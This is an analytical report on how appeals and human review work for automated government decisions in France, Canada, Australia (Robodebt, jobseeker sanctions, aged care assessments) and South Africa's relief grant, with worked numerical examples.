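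She would have to rely on the appeal, but if a French authority does not answer an administrative appeal within two months, its silence generally counts as a rejection. She could then go to court, but possibly nobody in the agency would have opened her file, despite the ban on automated answers.

### What the Defender of Rights found

France's Defender of Rights (Défenseur des droits), an independent authority that handles complaints about public services, examined the system in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024). It had received few complaints about algorithms, but that is no evidence that the safeguards work. People cannot directly see whether a decision was automated or how the algorithm worked, so they dispute the result more than the process. Some complaints suggested problems that could affect many people, notably in Affelnet, the procedure that assigns pupils to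 upper secondary schools.

The Defender also questioned how much officials contribute to decisions that authorities call "partially automated". The label matters because the bans on using sensitive data and self-revising algorithms apply only to fully automated decisions.

The same report repeats an earlier warning that moving services online shuts out ten million people. Many of them would presumably also find it hard to appeal online.

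### Canada: four levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, rather than a statute. It took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board revised it in June 2025, after a fourth review, and gave departments a year to make existing systems comply. The directive covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official approve the software's output.

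Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The score places the system on one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effects on people | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | Software may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Software may |
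| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | A person must |

Higher levels also have stricter requirements for explanation and outside expert review. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge a decision, but the directive does not create an appeal where the law provides none.

The department scores its own system. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions such as consultation and testing, the assessment takes 15% off the impact score. A system that scored 55% would fall from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. That is a questionable exchange, because wide consultation about a system does not replace an official who could notice a mistaken identity.

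The weight on reversibility is also awkward. An agency can correct a wrongly refused benefit by paying the arrears later, but only if somebody discovers the error, and arrears do not reverse the harm if the claimant has already lost her home. Rating a system at Level II therefore means assuming that people will appeal and that the appeals will work, which the questionnaire cannot establish.

There is little public evidence on whether departments comply. In 2024 a research group led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario counted about 300 automated tools in federal use, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. This gap overstates non-compliance, because many of the tools made no decisions about people and the directive did not cover systems that predated April 2020. Still, the public could not read an assessment for most of the tools. The assessments also describe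 the safeguards a department plans and do not record how often its officials disagree with the system.

### A person at the appeal or at the first decision

The invented benefits agency gives a rough idea of how many reviewers each approach needs. Its 40 appeal reviewers correct 400 of its 20,000 wrong refusals a year. Checking every refusal fully would take 800 reviewers, who would correct 8,000 if they too caught 40% of the wrong refusals they reviewed.

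Few governments would pay for that, but there is a much cheaper way to involve a person in the first decision. Officials who spent 90 seconds on each refusal could sign all 200,000 in about 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. If they caught just 2% of the errors, they would correct as many as the 40 appeal reviewers do.

A quick check might well catch mistakes that are visible in the file, such as confusing two people who have the same name but different dates of birth. It will not find mistakes that only the claimant can reveal unless the agency asks her for evidence before refusing the claim, which takes far longer than 90 seconds.

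Those three signatures could also weaken claimants' legal protections. The Finnish provisions apply only when no person checks and approves the decision, so the agency would no longer have to tell claimants that software was involved. The new law would also no longer require that claimants be able to request rectification free of charge if the agency refuses them, although other Finnish statutes often give them that right.

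The Finnish tax bill proposed a compromise for requests to pay tax in instalments, where taxpayers cannot appeal a refusal. They could state in their online request that they did not want software to decide it, and the Tax Administration could then automate only an approval. A person would have to consider the request before it was refused, so taxpayers who used the option would not need to challenge a refusal to get human review. But they would have to know when they applied that they might need it.

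## Robodebt in Australia: review that almost nobody reached

Unlike Finland, France and Canada, which wrote special safeguards for automated decisions, Australia relied on its ordinary system of review when it automated the recovery of welfare debts in 2015. In principle this system was generous, because people on benefits could have a tribunal review the merits of a decision free of charge. The scheme, soon known as Robodebt, raised 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The government abandoned the scheme in November 2019.

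### How an average became a debt

Before Robodebt, Centrelink, the Australian benefits office, checked claimants' declared earnings against tax records, and officials investigated the mismatches. Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes Robodebt as little more than this process without the human investigators. Carney is an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney who sat on the tribunal and ruled against the scheme in 2017.

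The tax records gave a person's total earnings over many months, but the benefit depended on what the person earned each fortnight. The software therefore used income averaging. It divided the total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one.

Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. (All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.) Under an invented but typical rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight. He earned nothing while he was claiming, so he was entitled to the full $600 a fortnight and owes nothing.

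The software spreads the year's earnings of $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. Earning that much would reduce the benefit by $400, so the software calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights he claimed, or $5,200 in all.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but Carney notes in *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026) that the department's own data showed fewer than one in ten of its clients had them. The tax record itself could be accurate, so an official who checked only whether the man had earned $26,000 would have confirmed the debt.

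The law required the department to prove that a debt existed, but it gave people the averaged figure and left them to disprove it. Joel Townsend, who directs the Monash Law Clinics, told the legal magazine LSJ that the scheme effectively shifted the onus of proof from Centrelink onto recipients. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, so in 2016 someone might have needed payslips from a casual job six years earlier. The department steered people towards a website, and at one stage it deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off its notices.

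Officials raised about 20,000 debts a year when they did the work manually. At its peak, Robodebt raised 20,000 a week. If 5% of people asked for a review and each reviewer closed 250 files a year, as in the invented agency, four reviewers could have dealt with the manual debts, but a full year at the peak rate would have required 208.

### One wrong debt in 2,000

Few Robodebt cases reached the tribunal. Carney calculates that their number equalled 0.05% of the 794,000 unfounded debts. He calls this calculation a world first, made possible because a class action settlement supplied the total number of unfounded debts.

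The number of tribunal cases was harder to find, because the department had not labelled its Robodebt files. Staff of a royal commission, a public inquiry that reported on the scheme in July 2023, had to go through the debt files by hand, looking for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Such runs are a sign of averaging, because most clients' earnings vary.

A share of 0.05% implies about 400 cases. Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, told Parliament there were more than 500, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That would raise the share to roughly 0.06%. The share is still small when counting people instead of debts. If every case came from a different person, about one in 1,300 of those affected reached the tribunal.

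Review corrected 2% of wrong refusals in the invented agency, which already seemed poor. The Robodebt tribunal could have corrected at most 0.05% of the unfounded debts, even if it had decided every case for the claimant.

The figure leaves out internal review, which claimants had to complete before they could go to the tribunal. The commission's staff could not feasibly repeat their search for that stage. Nobody knows how many people asked the department to look again, how many of them lost, or how many then gave up. A less important caution is that 794,000 is not a count of people who owed nothing. The debts were unfounded because an average could not prove them, but some people may have been overpaid.

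Without the missing numbers, it is unclear whether internal reviewers cancelled tens of thousands of debts once people found their payslips, or confirmed tens of thousands of false debts for people who were too tired or frightened to continue. If they cancelled that many, the department's own checks did much more good than the tribunal.

### Obstacles on the way to the tribunal

Internal review had two stages during Robodebt. The original decision-maker reconsidered the debt, although no statute required this, and then an authorised review officer reviewed it. The department allowed itself 49 days for a review and sometimes took much longer. Around 2022 it replaced the first stage with an explanation from a subject-matter expert, and Carney worries that people will still think this step is compulsory.

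A more serious obstacle was the legal meaning of "decision". Under a 1990 ruling of the High Court, Australia's highest court, a person can generally challenge only the final outcome of an official process. Carney reports that the department deliberately refused to make the final decision on a debt, or delayed it when people pressed. Without that decision, the department did not have to tell people about their right to external review, and the tribunal had nothing to review, even if someone had spent months arguing with Centrelink about the debt.

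People also had little idea what had gone wrong. By early 2018 it was widely known that some crude form of automation was generating the debts, but the government kept the details secret. Even the legal aid solicitors and the senior barrister Peter Hanks, who brought the Federal Court challenges, did not know exactly how the method worked. A claimant without a lawyer had little chance of explaining to a reviewer why a correct annual total had produced a false debt.

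Carney considers administrative burden a likely reason for the low number of appeals. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that Australian researchers have shown the effect only for access to benefits, not yet for access to review. Nobody has measured how many Robodebt cases each obstacle kept from review.

### Losing quietly

Many of the people who reached the tribunal won. On 8 March 2017 Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. At such a hearing, the man in the example could have shown that he had earned nothing while on benefits, and the tribunal could have set his debt aside.

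The Administrative Appeals Tribunal heard these cases. It had two tiers for social security, and the first sat in private and did not publish its reasons. The department never appealed to the second tier, which would have heard the case in public and published its ruling. According to Carney, the royal commission found that the department deliberately avoided appealing so that it would not get a ruling it had to apply to the whole scheme.

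Carney and Shorten agree that the government appealed none of the rulings against Robodebt, but the number of rulings is uncertain. Carney counts around 210 that found Robodebt unlawful, while Shorten cited 424 in which the tribunal had rejected averaging for all or part of a debt. They may be counting different things.

Losing these cases cost the government little money. Even 424 cancelled debts are a tiny fraction of the 794,000 debts raised, and the software could replace them in a few hours at its peak rate. The government also did not tell all tribunal members about the earlier rulings or mention them in later cases, as Carney explained to the University of Sydney (2023). A member with a new Robodebt case might therefore have to work out the legal problem from scratch.

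The rulings did not circulate well inside the department either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). No official could read all of the tribunal's decisions, which numbered about 13,000 a year. But Bundy should surely have known that the tribunal had found the debts unenforceable, since her staff were deciding whether to uphold those debts.

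A Federal Court judge later concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had heeded the tribunal's decisions, or appealed them so that a court could settle the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes this conclusion as a lesson for other agencies.

### A test case and a class action

The scheme ended because Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government could not confine the case to her. According to Carney (2020), the government conceded that it could not defend the case and abandoned the scheme the next morning, 19 November 2019. In its order of 27 November, the court treated the debt decision as irrational in law because no proper evidence supported it.

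Amato's case could easily have disappeared too. Carney's account for the University of Sydney suggests it survived only because the government would not agree to pay interest on money it had collected and had to return.

The order was public, and its reasoning applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone. In May 2020 the government began a systemic correction, announcing refunds that it estimated at $721 million for around 373,000 people. A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, settled in 2021, and the government eventually had to repay or write off $1.751 billion.

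Redress was very slow. The government abandoned the scheme 32 months after Carney's first ruling. The Federal Court approved a second settlement, with a further $475 million in compensation, only on 23 June 2026. By then some people had waited about ten years for full redress. By contrast, Carney points to a 1977 case about unemployment payments in which the High Court gave a comparable ruling within months.

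A court could stop Robodebt because it was unlawful. Carney asks what would happen to a scheme with the same faults but a sound legal basis. If Parliament had authorised averaging, the man in the example would still have received a demand for money he should never have owed. His lawyers would have had no obvious legal error to challenge in court, and a tribunal would have had to apply the statute.

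### The new tribunal and its first referral

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 14 October 2024. It can publish anonymised versions of important rulings, and a panel of senior members can give guidance that other members must take into account. An agency that loses a case can therefore no longer rely on keeping the ruling secret by not appealing.

The tribunal still chooses which decisions to publish. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, after finalising 4,358 such cases in the period to 30 June. Second-tier social security hearings, which used to be public, now take place in private.

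The more ambitious reform concerns faults that affect many people. The tribunal's president must report any systemic issues in its cases to the relevant ministers and agencies, and to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government revived in 2024. An agency then has three months to tell the council what it has done, and the annual reports of the tribunal and the council must cover the referrals. A speech on the bill, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), presented such provisions as a way to prevent another Robodebt. But the law does not guarantee that an agency will meet the deadline or fix the fault.

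Justice Emilios Kyrou made the first referral in December 2024. For years Centrelink had misapplied the law on earnings that spanned two benefit fortnights, which produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry.

That decision was not as bad as it looks, because the department had already suspended recovery of the affected debts and the courts were already considering how to apply the law. Parliament later validated most of the old calculations and provided compensation of up to $600 a person. Carney thinks the tribunal passed its first test "with flying colours", but the test was fairly easy because the Commonwealth Ombudsman had published a report on the same problem in August 2023. The referral showed that the tribunal would pass on a known fault, but it didn't show whether the tribunal could find a new one.

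The episode also exposed a limit on individual review. If someone requests a review of a payment rate more than 13 weeks after being told of it, a favourable decision generally applies only to future payments. Most people with an old error could therefore have won their case and still received nothing for the years affected by the error.

### Unlawful sanctions on jobseekers

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people for failing to meet the conditions of their benefit, was a harder test of human review. Private employment providers handle much of its administration, and an app shows jobseekers whether they are in the green, orange or red zone. Usually, the penalty is that payments are suspended, then back-paid once the person complies. Repeated failures can lead to reduced payments and eventually cancellation.

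In April 2022 Parliament made cancelling payments a discretionary penalty instead of a mandatory one, so that somebody would have to consider the person's circumstances first. Nobody reprogrammed the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. The Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. The department had asked the consultancy Deloitte to check the system, but Deloitte could not give an assurance that any part of it complied with the law.

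Permanent losses of benefit were rare, at around 50 a quarter, but suspensions were common. In one quarter Deloitte counted 194,670 people with a suspended payment, about 30% of those subject to the rules. The Ombudsman warned that even a short suspension could be catastrophic for them. Carney cites an estimate that about 310,000 people risked having their payments cancelled because the software counted a 28-day period from the wrong date.

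Neither the old tribunal nor the new one detected the unlawful cancellations, partly because few such cases were likely to reach them. If one in ten of the people who lost their benefit had appealed, the tribunal would have received about five such cases a quarter, among some 1,500 social security cases. Suspensions and demerit points were far more common, but jobseekers could not take them to the tribunal because they don't count as final decisions. In fairness to the new tribunal, it opened two and a half years after the unlawful cancellations began.

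The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, found that providers' records were often minimal and generic. When officials overturned a decision that a jobseeker had failed to meet an obligation, 61% of the time they did so because of newly disclosed information. Many of these people had a good explanation, but the system penalised them before anyone had properly heard it. The department has since promised to involve public servants in every decision to impose sanctions.

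### Repairing individual cases and repairing systems

The Australian Government says it has accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, fully or in principle, and has provided money to carry them out. It has created the new tribunal, given the Ombudsman wider access to agency records, and made officials legally responsible for assisting investigations. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) calls the tribunal's creation a "momentous reform" but acknowledges that many difficulties from the transition continue.

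The commission's own list has 57 recommendations. The one left out appears to be its proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, which the government rejected. This omission is substantial because a future government could keep the workings of a similar scheme secret in the same way.

Carney concludes that the reforms have restored individual review but neglected systemic harm. He compares relying on individual cases to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with "a child's pop gun". He is persuasive about systemic harm, but individual review has been restored mainly for people who get as far as the tribunal. Claimants still have to complete internal review first, and Carney himself sees no action to reduce that burden. The Administrative Review Council has at least taken up the problem, in a social security paper whose first key issue is internal review, including its delays and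 its effect on appeals.

Carney wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) similarly recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body might be too timid. The Ombudsman already had strong powers during Robodebt but did not use them fully, and left doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. But the Ombudsman's work on the jobseeker sanctions exposed faults that the tribunal had missed, which is good evidence for having investigators who can examine a system without waiting for an appeal.

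Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in November 2024, and in July 2026 the government promised to develop a framework for federal agencies, but Carney is not optimistic because it gave too little detail. Progress has been faster on some narrower rules, such as new provisions in the disability insurance law that are meant to ensure people learn when a computer program has made a decision about them.

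From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. They won't have to explain how the programs work. The man with the $5,200 debt could therefore learn from Centrelink's privacy policy that the agency used software, but not that the software had divided his earnings by 26.

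## South Africa's relief grant: an appeal that repeats the same check

Few people with a Robodebt debt ever reached a tribunal, but in South Africa people appeal by the million against refusals of the Social Relief of Distress grant. Almost all of them lose. The grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to about eight million adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) uses software to decide who qualifies, and the regulations forbid new evidence on appeal.

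### A funeral contribution counted as income

The government launched the grant in May 2020, when the Covid lockdown kept people away from SASSA's offices. Since April 2022 it has accepted applications only online, an administrative burden for people who may not own a phone.

The regulations exclude anyone who receives more than R624 a month in income or financial support, as Judge Leonard Twala (2025) sets out in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. To check this, SASSA may use the applicant's declaration, a questionnaire, government databases and information from banks. It has also scored applications for the risk of fraud, according to minutes of the Western Cape Provincial Parliament (2022).

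The databases belong to the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and other public bodies, and they are often out of date. Brenton van Vrede, who manages SASSA's grant operations, told the investigative group Open Secrets that employers did not always update their workers' unemployment insurance records. He also acknowledged, in the group's Daily Maverick article, that the databases had excluded many people who should have qualified. The tax records could be 18 months out of date.

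In 2022 the government therefore added a monthly check with the banks. SASSA sends them a file of applicants and recipients. Each bank's program adds up all the money that entered a person's account in the previous month, regardless of who sent it or why, and the bank tells SASSA whether the total exceeded R624. If the bank's answer conflicts with a database, SASSA follows the bank, although applicants gave the court unchallenged evidence that a database match could also lead to a refusal.

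Buhle Sibya, from near Amanzimtoti in KwaZulu-Natal, was unemployed and used the grant to support herself and her daughter. She received it every month from March 2021 until January 2023, when SASSA told her that the bank check had found additional income. Sibya testified that her mother had just died and that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards the burial.

The program's arithmetic was correct. The account had received R1,000, R376 over the limit, so Sibya no longer qualified. But the money was for a funeral, and no more would arrive the next month. As with the averaged Robodebt debts, an official who checked only the figure would have confirmed the mistake.

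### Appealing against a bank total

If Sibya had appealed, she would have had to do so within 90 days, again only online. According to The Citizen, the applicant enters an identity number or phone number, receives a PIN by text message, chooses "appeal" and picks a reason from a list. The answer should come by text message within another 90 days.

Regulation 6(c) bars applicants from submitting on appeal "any evidence or information" that they did not provide when they applied. If Sibya's mother died after Sibya last filled in the form, Sibya could not have mentioned the R1,000 there, so she could not have explained it on appeal. A second check of the same month's deposits would have found the R1,000 again.

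An appeal can still succeed if the record has changed. For example, someone might pass a second check after her former employer removes her from the unemployment insurance database. But repeating the check doesn't help someone whose deposit the rules misclassify.

Appeals used to involve a different check from the first decision. According to van Vrede, SASSA first tried using bank data in appeals, to reassess people whom the databases had excluded. A person refused because of an old employment record could then be reassessed using more recent information. Appeals lost that advantage once the government made the bank check part of the first decision. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, argue that appeals now repeat the same flawed checks. The two organisations brought the court case against the regulations.

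Formally, people decide these appeals. The minister for social development appoints an Independent Tribunal, which South Africa's Parliament describes as impartial and separate from SASSA. The Citizen reports that its members are independent professionals who also handle appeals about the older grants.

The number of appeals makes it hard to believe that the tribunal read many of the files. In a reply to Parliament reproduced by People's Assembly, the minister said that the tribunal had received 3,595,147 appeals about the relief grant for the four months from April to July 2022. By 30 September it had decided 516,442 of them. Just over three million were outstanding, all reportedly still within the 90-day limit. The tribunal had received 2,591 appeals about all other social grants combined.

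At that pace, nearly 11 million appeals would arrive in a year. If a tribunal member spent ten minutes on each, the work would occupy about 1,100 people full-time. GCIS's *Social Development*, a summary of the department's budget, puts spending on appeals at R114.3 million over three years, or less than R4 per appeal at the 2022 volume. Software therefore probably decides most appeals, regardless of who formally signs the result.

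In the early days of the bank check, someone who disputed a result could also call SASSA. Its IT staff passed the record to their counterparts at the bank, who checked whether the program had made a mistake. Van Vrede thinks errors are unlikely because the program simply adds up deposits. But a complaint like Sibya's would have failed here too, because she did not dispute the arithmetic.

An unusually large number of people use these appeals. In April 2022, about 8.1 million people applied and SASSA approved 5.6 million, leaving roughly 2.5 million refusals. The tribunal recorded 1,165,369 appeals for that month, equal to nearly half of the refusals. The short online form evidently makes appealing easy, at least for people who managed to apply online.

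The wait is much harder to justify. By the time an appeal is decided on the ninetieth day, three more monthly payments, worth R1,110 in total, would have been due. Winning the appeal doesn't guarantee payment either. Both sides in the court case accepted that 10% to 15% of approved applicants go unpaid each month, which SASSA blamed on early technical problems and incorrect bank or phone details.

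### What a 99% rejection rate can show

The two organisations told the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026 that the system had a 33% database error rate, meaning wrongful exclusions, and rejected 99% of appeals. They called these figures a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

The second figure is fairly close to the government's own numbers. In 2024 the Department of Social Development said around 2% of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded. The Citizen also reports about 112,000 successful appeals in the previous financial year, which would be 1.1% if the 10 million covers the same year. John Mokoele, the department's director of appeals, credited better data validation and said most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results".

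Mokoele evidently took the rejections as a sign that the checks were working, and the two organisations took them as a sign that the system was failing. The rate alone cannot settle this, because it depends on two kinds of appellant:

*Appeal rejection rate = share correctly refused × chance that a correct refusal stands + share wrongly refused × chance that a wrong refusal stands*

If the appeal runs the same test on the same data, a wrong refusal is as likely to stand as a correct one. If, for example, 99% of each kind stand, then 99% of appeals will be rejected whether SASSA was right about every appellant or wrong about half of them.

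Now suppose that reviewers could see new evidence and upheld only 20% of wrong refusals. The rejection rate would fall to about 60% if half the appellants had been wrongly refused, and stay at 99% if none had. A high rejection rate is therefore some evidence of good first decisions when reviewers can find mistakes, but almost none when they cannot. Appealing also takes much less effort than usual, so many people with weak cases may try it, which would raise the rejection rate under any procedure.

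The 33% figure is at least about first decisions. Twala's judgment describes a similar estimate from an October 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a Treasury team. They suggested that the checks rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, and that these people might account for almost all rejections at the time. But they inferred this from how often people move in and out of work and from the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old, without checking individual refusals. The estimate also predates the monthly bank test.

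By SASSA's own account, it rejected 3.3 million applications in the grant's first months, 2.1 million of them because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, the agency later said that up to 85% of those 2.1 million rejections might have been wrong. That would be almost 1.8 million people, but 85% is an upper limit and the actual number could be much lower.

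SASSA could get better evidence inexpensively by letting an outside body review a random sample of 1,000 refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The body's investigators would ask each person what the deposits were for, look at the bank statements and decide the case again. That sample would be large enough to estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about three percentage points. At an hour a case, the review would take one person around seven and a half months. A matching sample of approvals would show how often the checks let through people who do not qualify.

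The investigators would have to report two results, because the parties disagree about the law as well as the facts. The government counts almost any deposit as income or financial support, so SASSA was right to refuse Sibya under that reading. The burial money does not count under the reading Twala adopted.

### The state's case

The Department of Social Development defends the bank check as one of the most effective ways to establish an applicant's means in a particular month. The Treasury argues that a large public benefit needs protection against fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method is as reliable. Bank data are more recent than an 18-month-old tax record. The Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, acknowledged at the appeal hearing that the system was imperfect but said that "some compromises have to be made", as Damons (2026) reports in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*.

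Herman van Eeden, who represented SASSA and the department, told the judges that the system covered about 15 million people and that involving officials would cause "administrative paralysis". This is a serious objection to having officials do the whole job, since spending ten minutes a month on each person would require nearly 19,000 full-time staff. But it is a much weaker objection to letting people explain a deposit on appeal, because officials would need to read only the explanations that could change the result.

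Van Eeden's answer to the outdated databases was that people could appeal and have their information corrected. This would address the problem if appeals allowed new evidence, but regulation 6(c) forbids it. According to Twala's judgment, the government had already conceded in 2024 that the appeal was too narrow and would have to become a full rehearing. Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice told Daily Maverick that only the Treasury, not the department or SASSA, had conceded this.

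The argument about money is stronger. The Treasury says any extra spending would have to come from other programmes, and that the country's small tax base and rising debt leave little room. Marcus put the cost of what the two organisations want at R93 billion to R139 billion, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rise. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* gives a lower Treasury estimate from October 2026, in which the annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion if the High Court's ruling stands.

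Jason Brickhill, who represents the two organisations, objected that the Treasury had presented the maximum cost without comparing it with the whole social assistance budget. Much of the cost comes from raising the grant and the limit, which is a separate question from whether SASSA should consider a person's evidence.

The two questions do overlap on the definition of income. The Treasury told the High Court that disregarding gifts and loans could add up to R60 billion a year. At R370 a month, that would fund grants for about 13.5 million more people. If the estimate is roughly right, a more careful appeal would cost far more in grants than in staff, and the government has a financial reason to keep the appeal narrow.

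Judge Twala accepted that safeguards against fraud were necessary but found that officials had used the checks to hold down the number of recipients. The department had introduced the bank test to stay within a R44 billion budget for 10.5 million people. Only 5.2 million qualified at first, so the test excluded far more people than the budget required.

### A ruling on hold

On 23 January 2025, Twala declared the ban on new evidence unconstitutional, along with the database checks, the bank checks and the online-only rule. The judge defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular support that the person has a legal right to. Sibya's R1,000 meets neither definition.

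Twala doubted that a wider appeal alone would be enough, because applicants would wait too long for an answer after applying. The government asked for about two years to fix the problems. Twala gave it four months to produce plans for paying approved applicants and for raising the grant and the income limit, because many affected people did not know where their next meal would come from.

None of this has taken effect, because the government appealed, which suspended the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should not get help at a SASSA office. In late November the department was still waiting for the ruling before finalising its plans for a permanent income grant, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

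SASSA has contracted six banks to keep checking accounts until 31 July 2027. The contracts also cover the child support, disability and old-age grants, and the banks will check recipients of those grants every six months.

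## Aged care assessments in Australia: a reviewer who could not change the result

South Africa's regulations restrict what an appellant may tell a reviewer, while Australia's rules on home care for older people restrict what the reviewer may do with that information. Since 1 November 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool has decided how much care the government will fund for people who apply to Support at Home, a programme that helps them stay out of nursing homes. A trained assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers, but can't replace the result, even when it looks clinically wrong. Unlike Robodebt, the scheme has detailed legislation behind it, so an applicant who gets too little care can't win a challenge simply by showing that software made the decision.

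### From an interview to a funding level

According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and that about 24% of assessments take place by phone. The tool contains 11 standard clinical tests, covering areas such as mobility and memory, and the assessor uses the relevant ones. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that two algorithms then process the answers. One sets the funding level and the other sets the priority, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

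*Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had to disclose under freedom of information law, describes how the funding algorithm works. The algorithm first identifies what the person can do, then assesses how well their existing support meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

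Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose a woman copes well in the mornings and becomes confused every evening. If none of the structured questions captures that pattern, the assessor can describe it in a note. The note will help with planning her care but won't affect how much care she can afford.

The eight funding levels range from $10,731 to $78,106 a year (all amounts in this section are in Australian dollars). A mistake of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between $5,300 and $20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. At an assumed price of $100 an hour, that is between one and nearly four hours of help a week.

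The right level for a person is hard to determine. According to the same article, the best way to build such a tool is to study what care people with different needs require and whether that care produces good results. The designers instead asked experts to estimate how much support someone would need from the answers in an assessment. Experts can disagree about that, and each of the 11 tests has its own error rate. An assessor who thinks the algorithm is wrong may therefore be right, but there is no settled measure for checking the assessor or the algorithm.

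### The delegate's decision

Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 gives the choice of level to an assessment delegate, a person with legal authority to approve the result of an assessment. But the delegate must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules, and rule 81-10 sets out the criteria for each level. The department reads that rule as forbidding a delegate to approve any level of ongoing home support other than the one the tool produces.

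The software still has an override function. Delegates may use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department monitors how assessment organisations use the function and contacts those that do not follow its guidance.

At the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, answered that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the entries accurately represent the person. Somebody should do this, but the delegate has no authority to reach a different result, so these decisions are automated even though a person signs them.

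### What a reviewer can correct

The older person, or a supporter registered with the government, has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department for an internal review, which may take up to 90 days. A delegate who notices an error can request a correction within 42 days of the decision, so the organisation that made the mistake has roughly two weeks longer to act than the person it affects.

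An internal reviewer makes the section 78 decision again, and the department's guidance mentions no exception to rule 81-10 for reviews. The reviewer is therefore almost certainly bound by the same criteria as the delegate, which would let them correct the answers but not override the level those answers produce.

For example, the assessor may have recorded that the woman can shower alone when she can't. The reviewer can change the entry and run the algorithm again, and her level may rise. But if every entry is accurate and her evening confusion means she needs more help than the algorithm allows, running it again produces the same level. The reviewer could agree with her doctor, her family and the original assessor that she needs more care, and still have to confirm the decision.

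She could then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which is more independent than the department. It could correct the entry about showering, but it would then have to apply the same rule because it is bound by the same legislation. A court could consider whether the rule was valid or whether the department had misread it, but would not choose a funding level for her.

This arrangement may have a gap. In October 2025 an official pointed out in an email that the rules cover only the first two steps of the algorithm and omit the regression equations (formulas fitted to data from earlier assessments) behind the compounding factors. A lawyer could argue that the tribunal must follow the written criteria but need not accept the result of equations that the rules never mention. The department took legal advice on the tool's outcomes that month but blacked it out before releasing the emails.

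### Results of the first reviews

By April 2026 the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department had finalised 606 of 989 requests by early June.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
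| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

The department changed 59% of the decisions that Liao's figures show it either affirmed or changed. Even if it affirmed the decisions in all 65 unexplained cases, the share would still be 46%. The earlier 13% was probably so low partly because "finalised" included requests that people had withdrawn or had no right to make.

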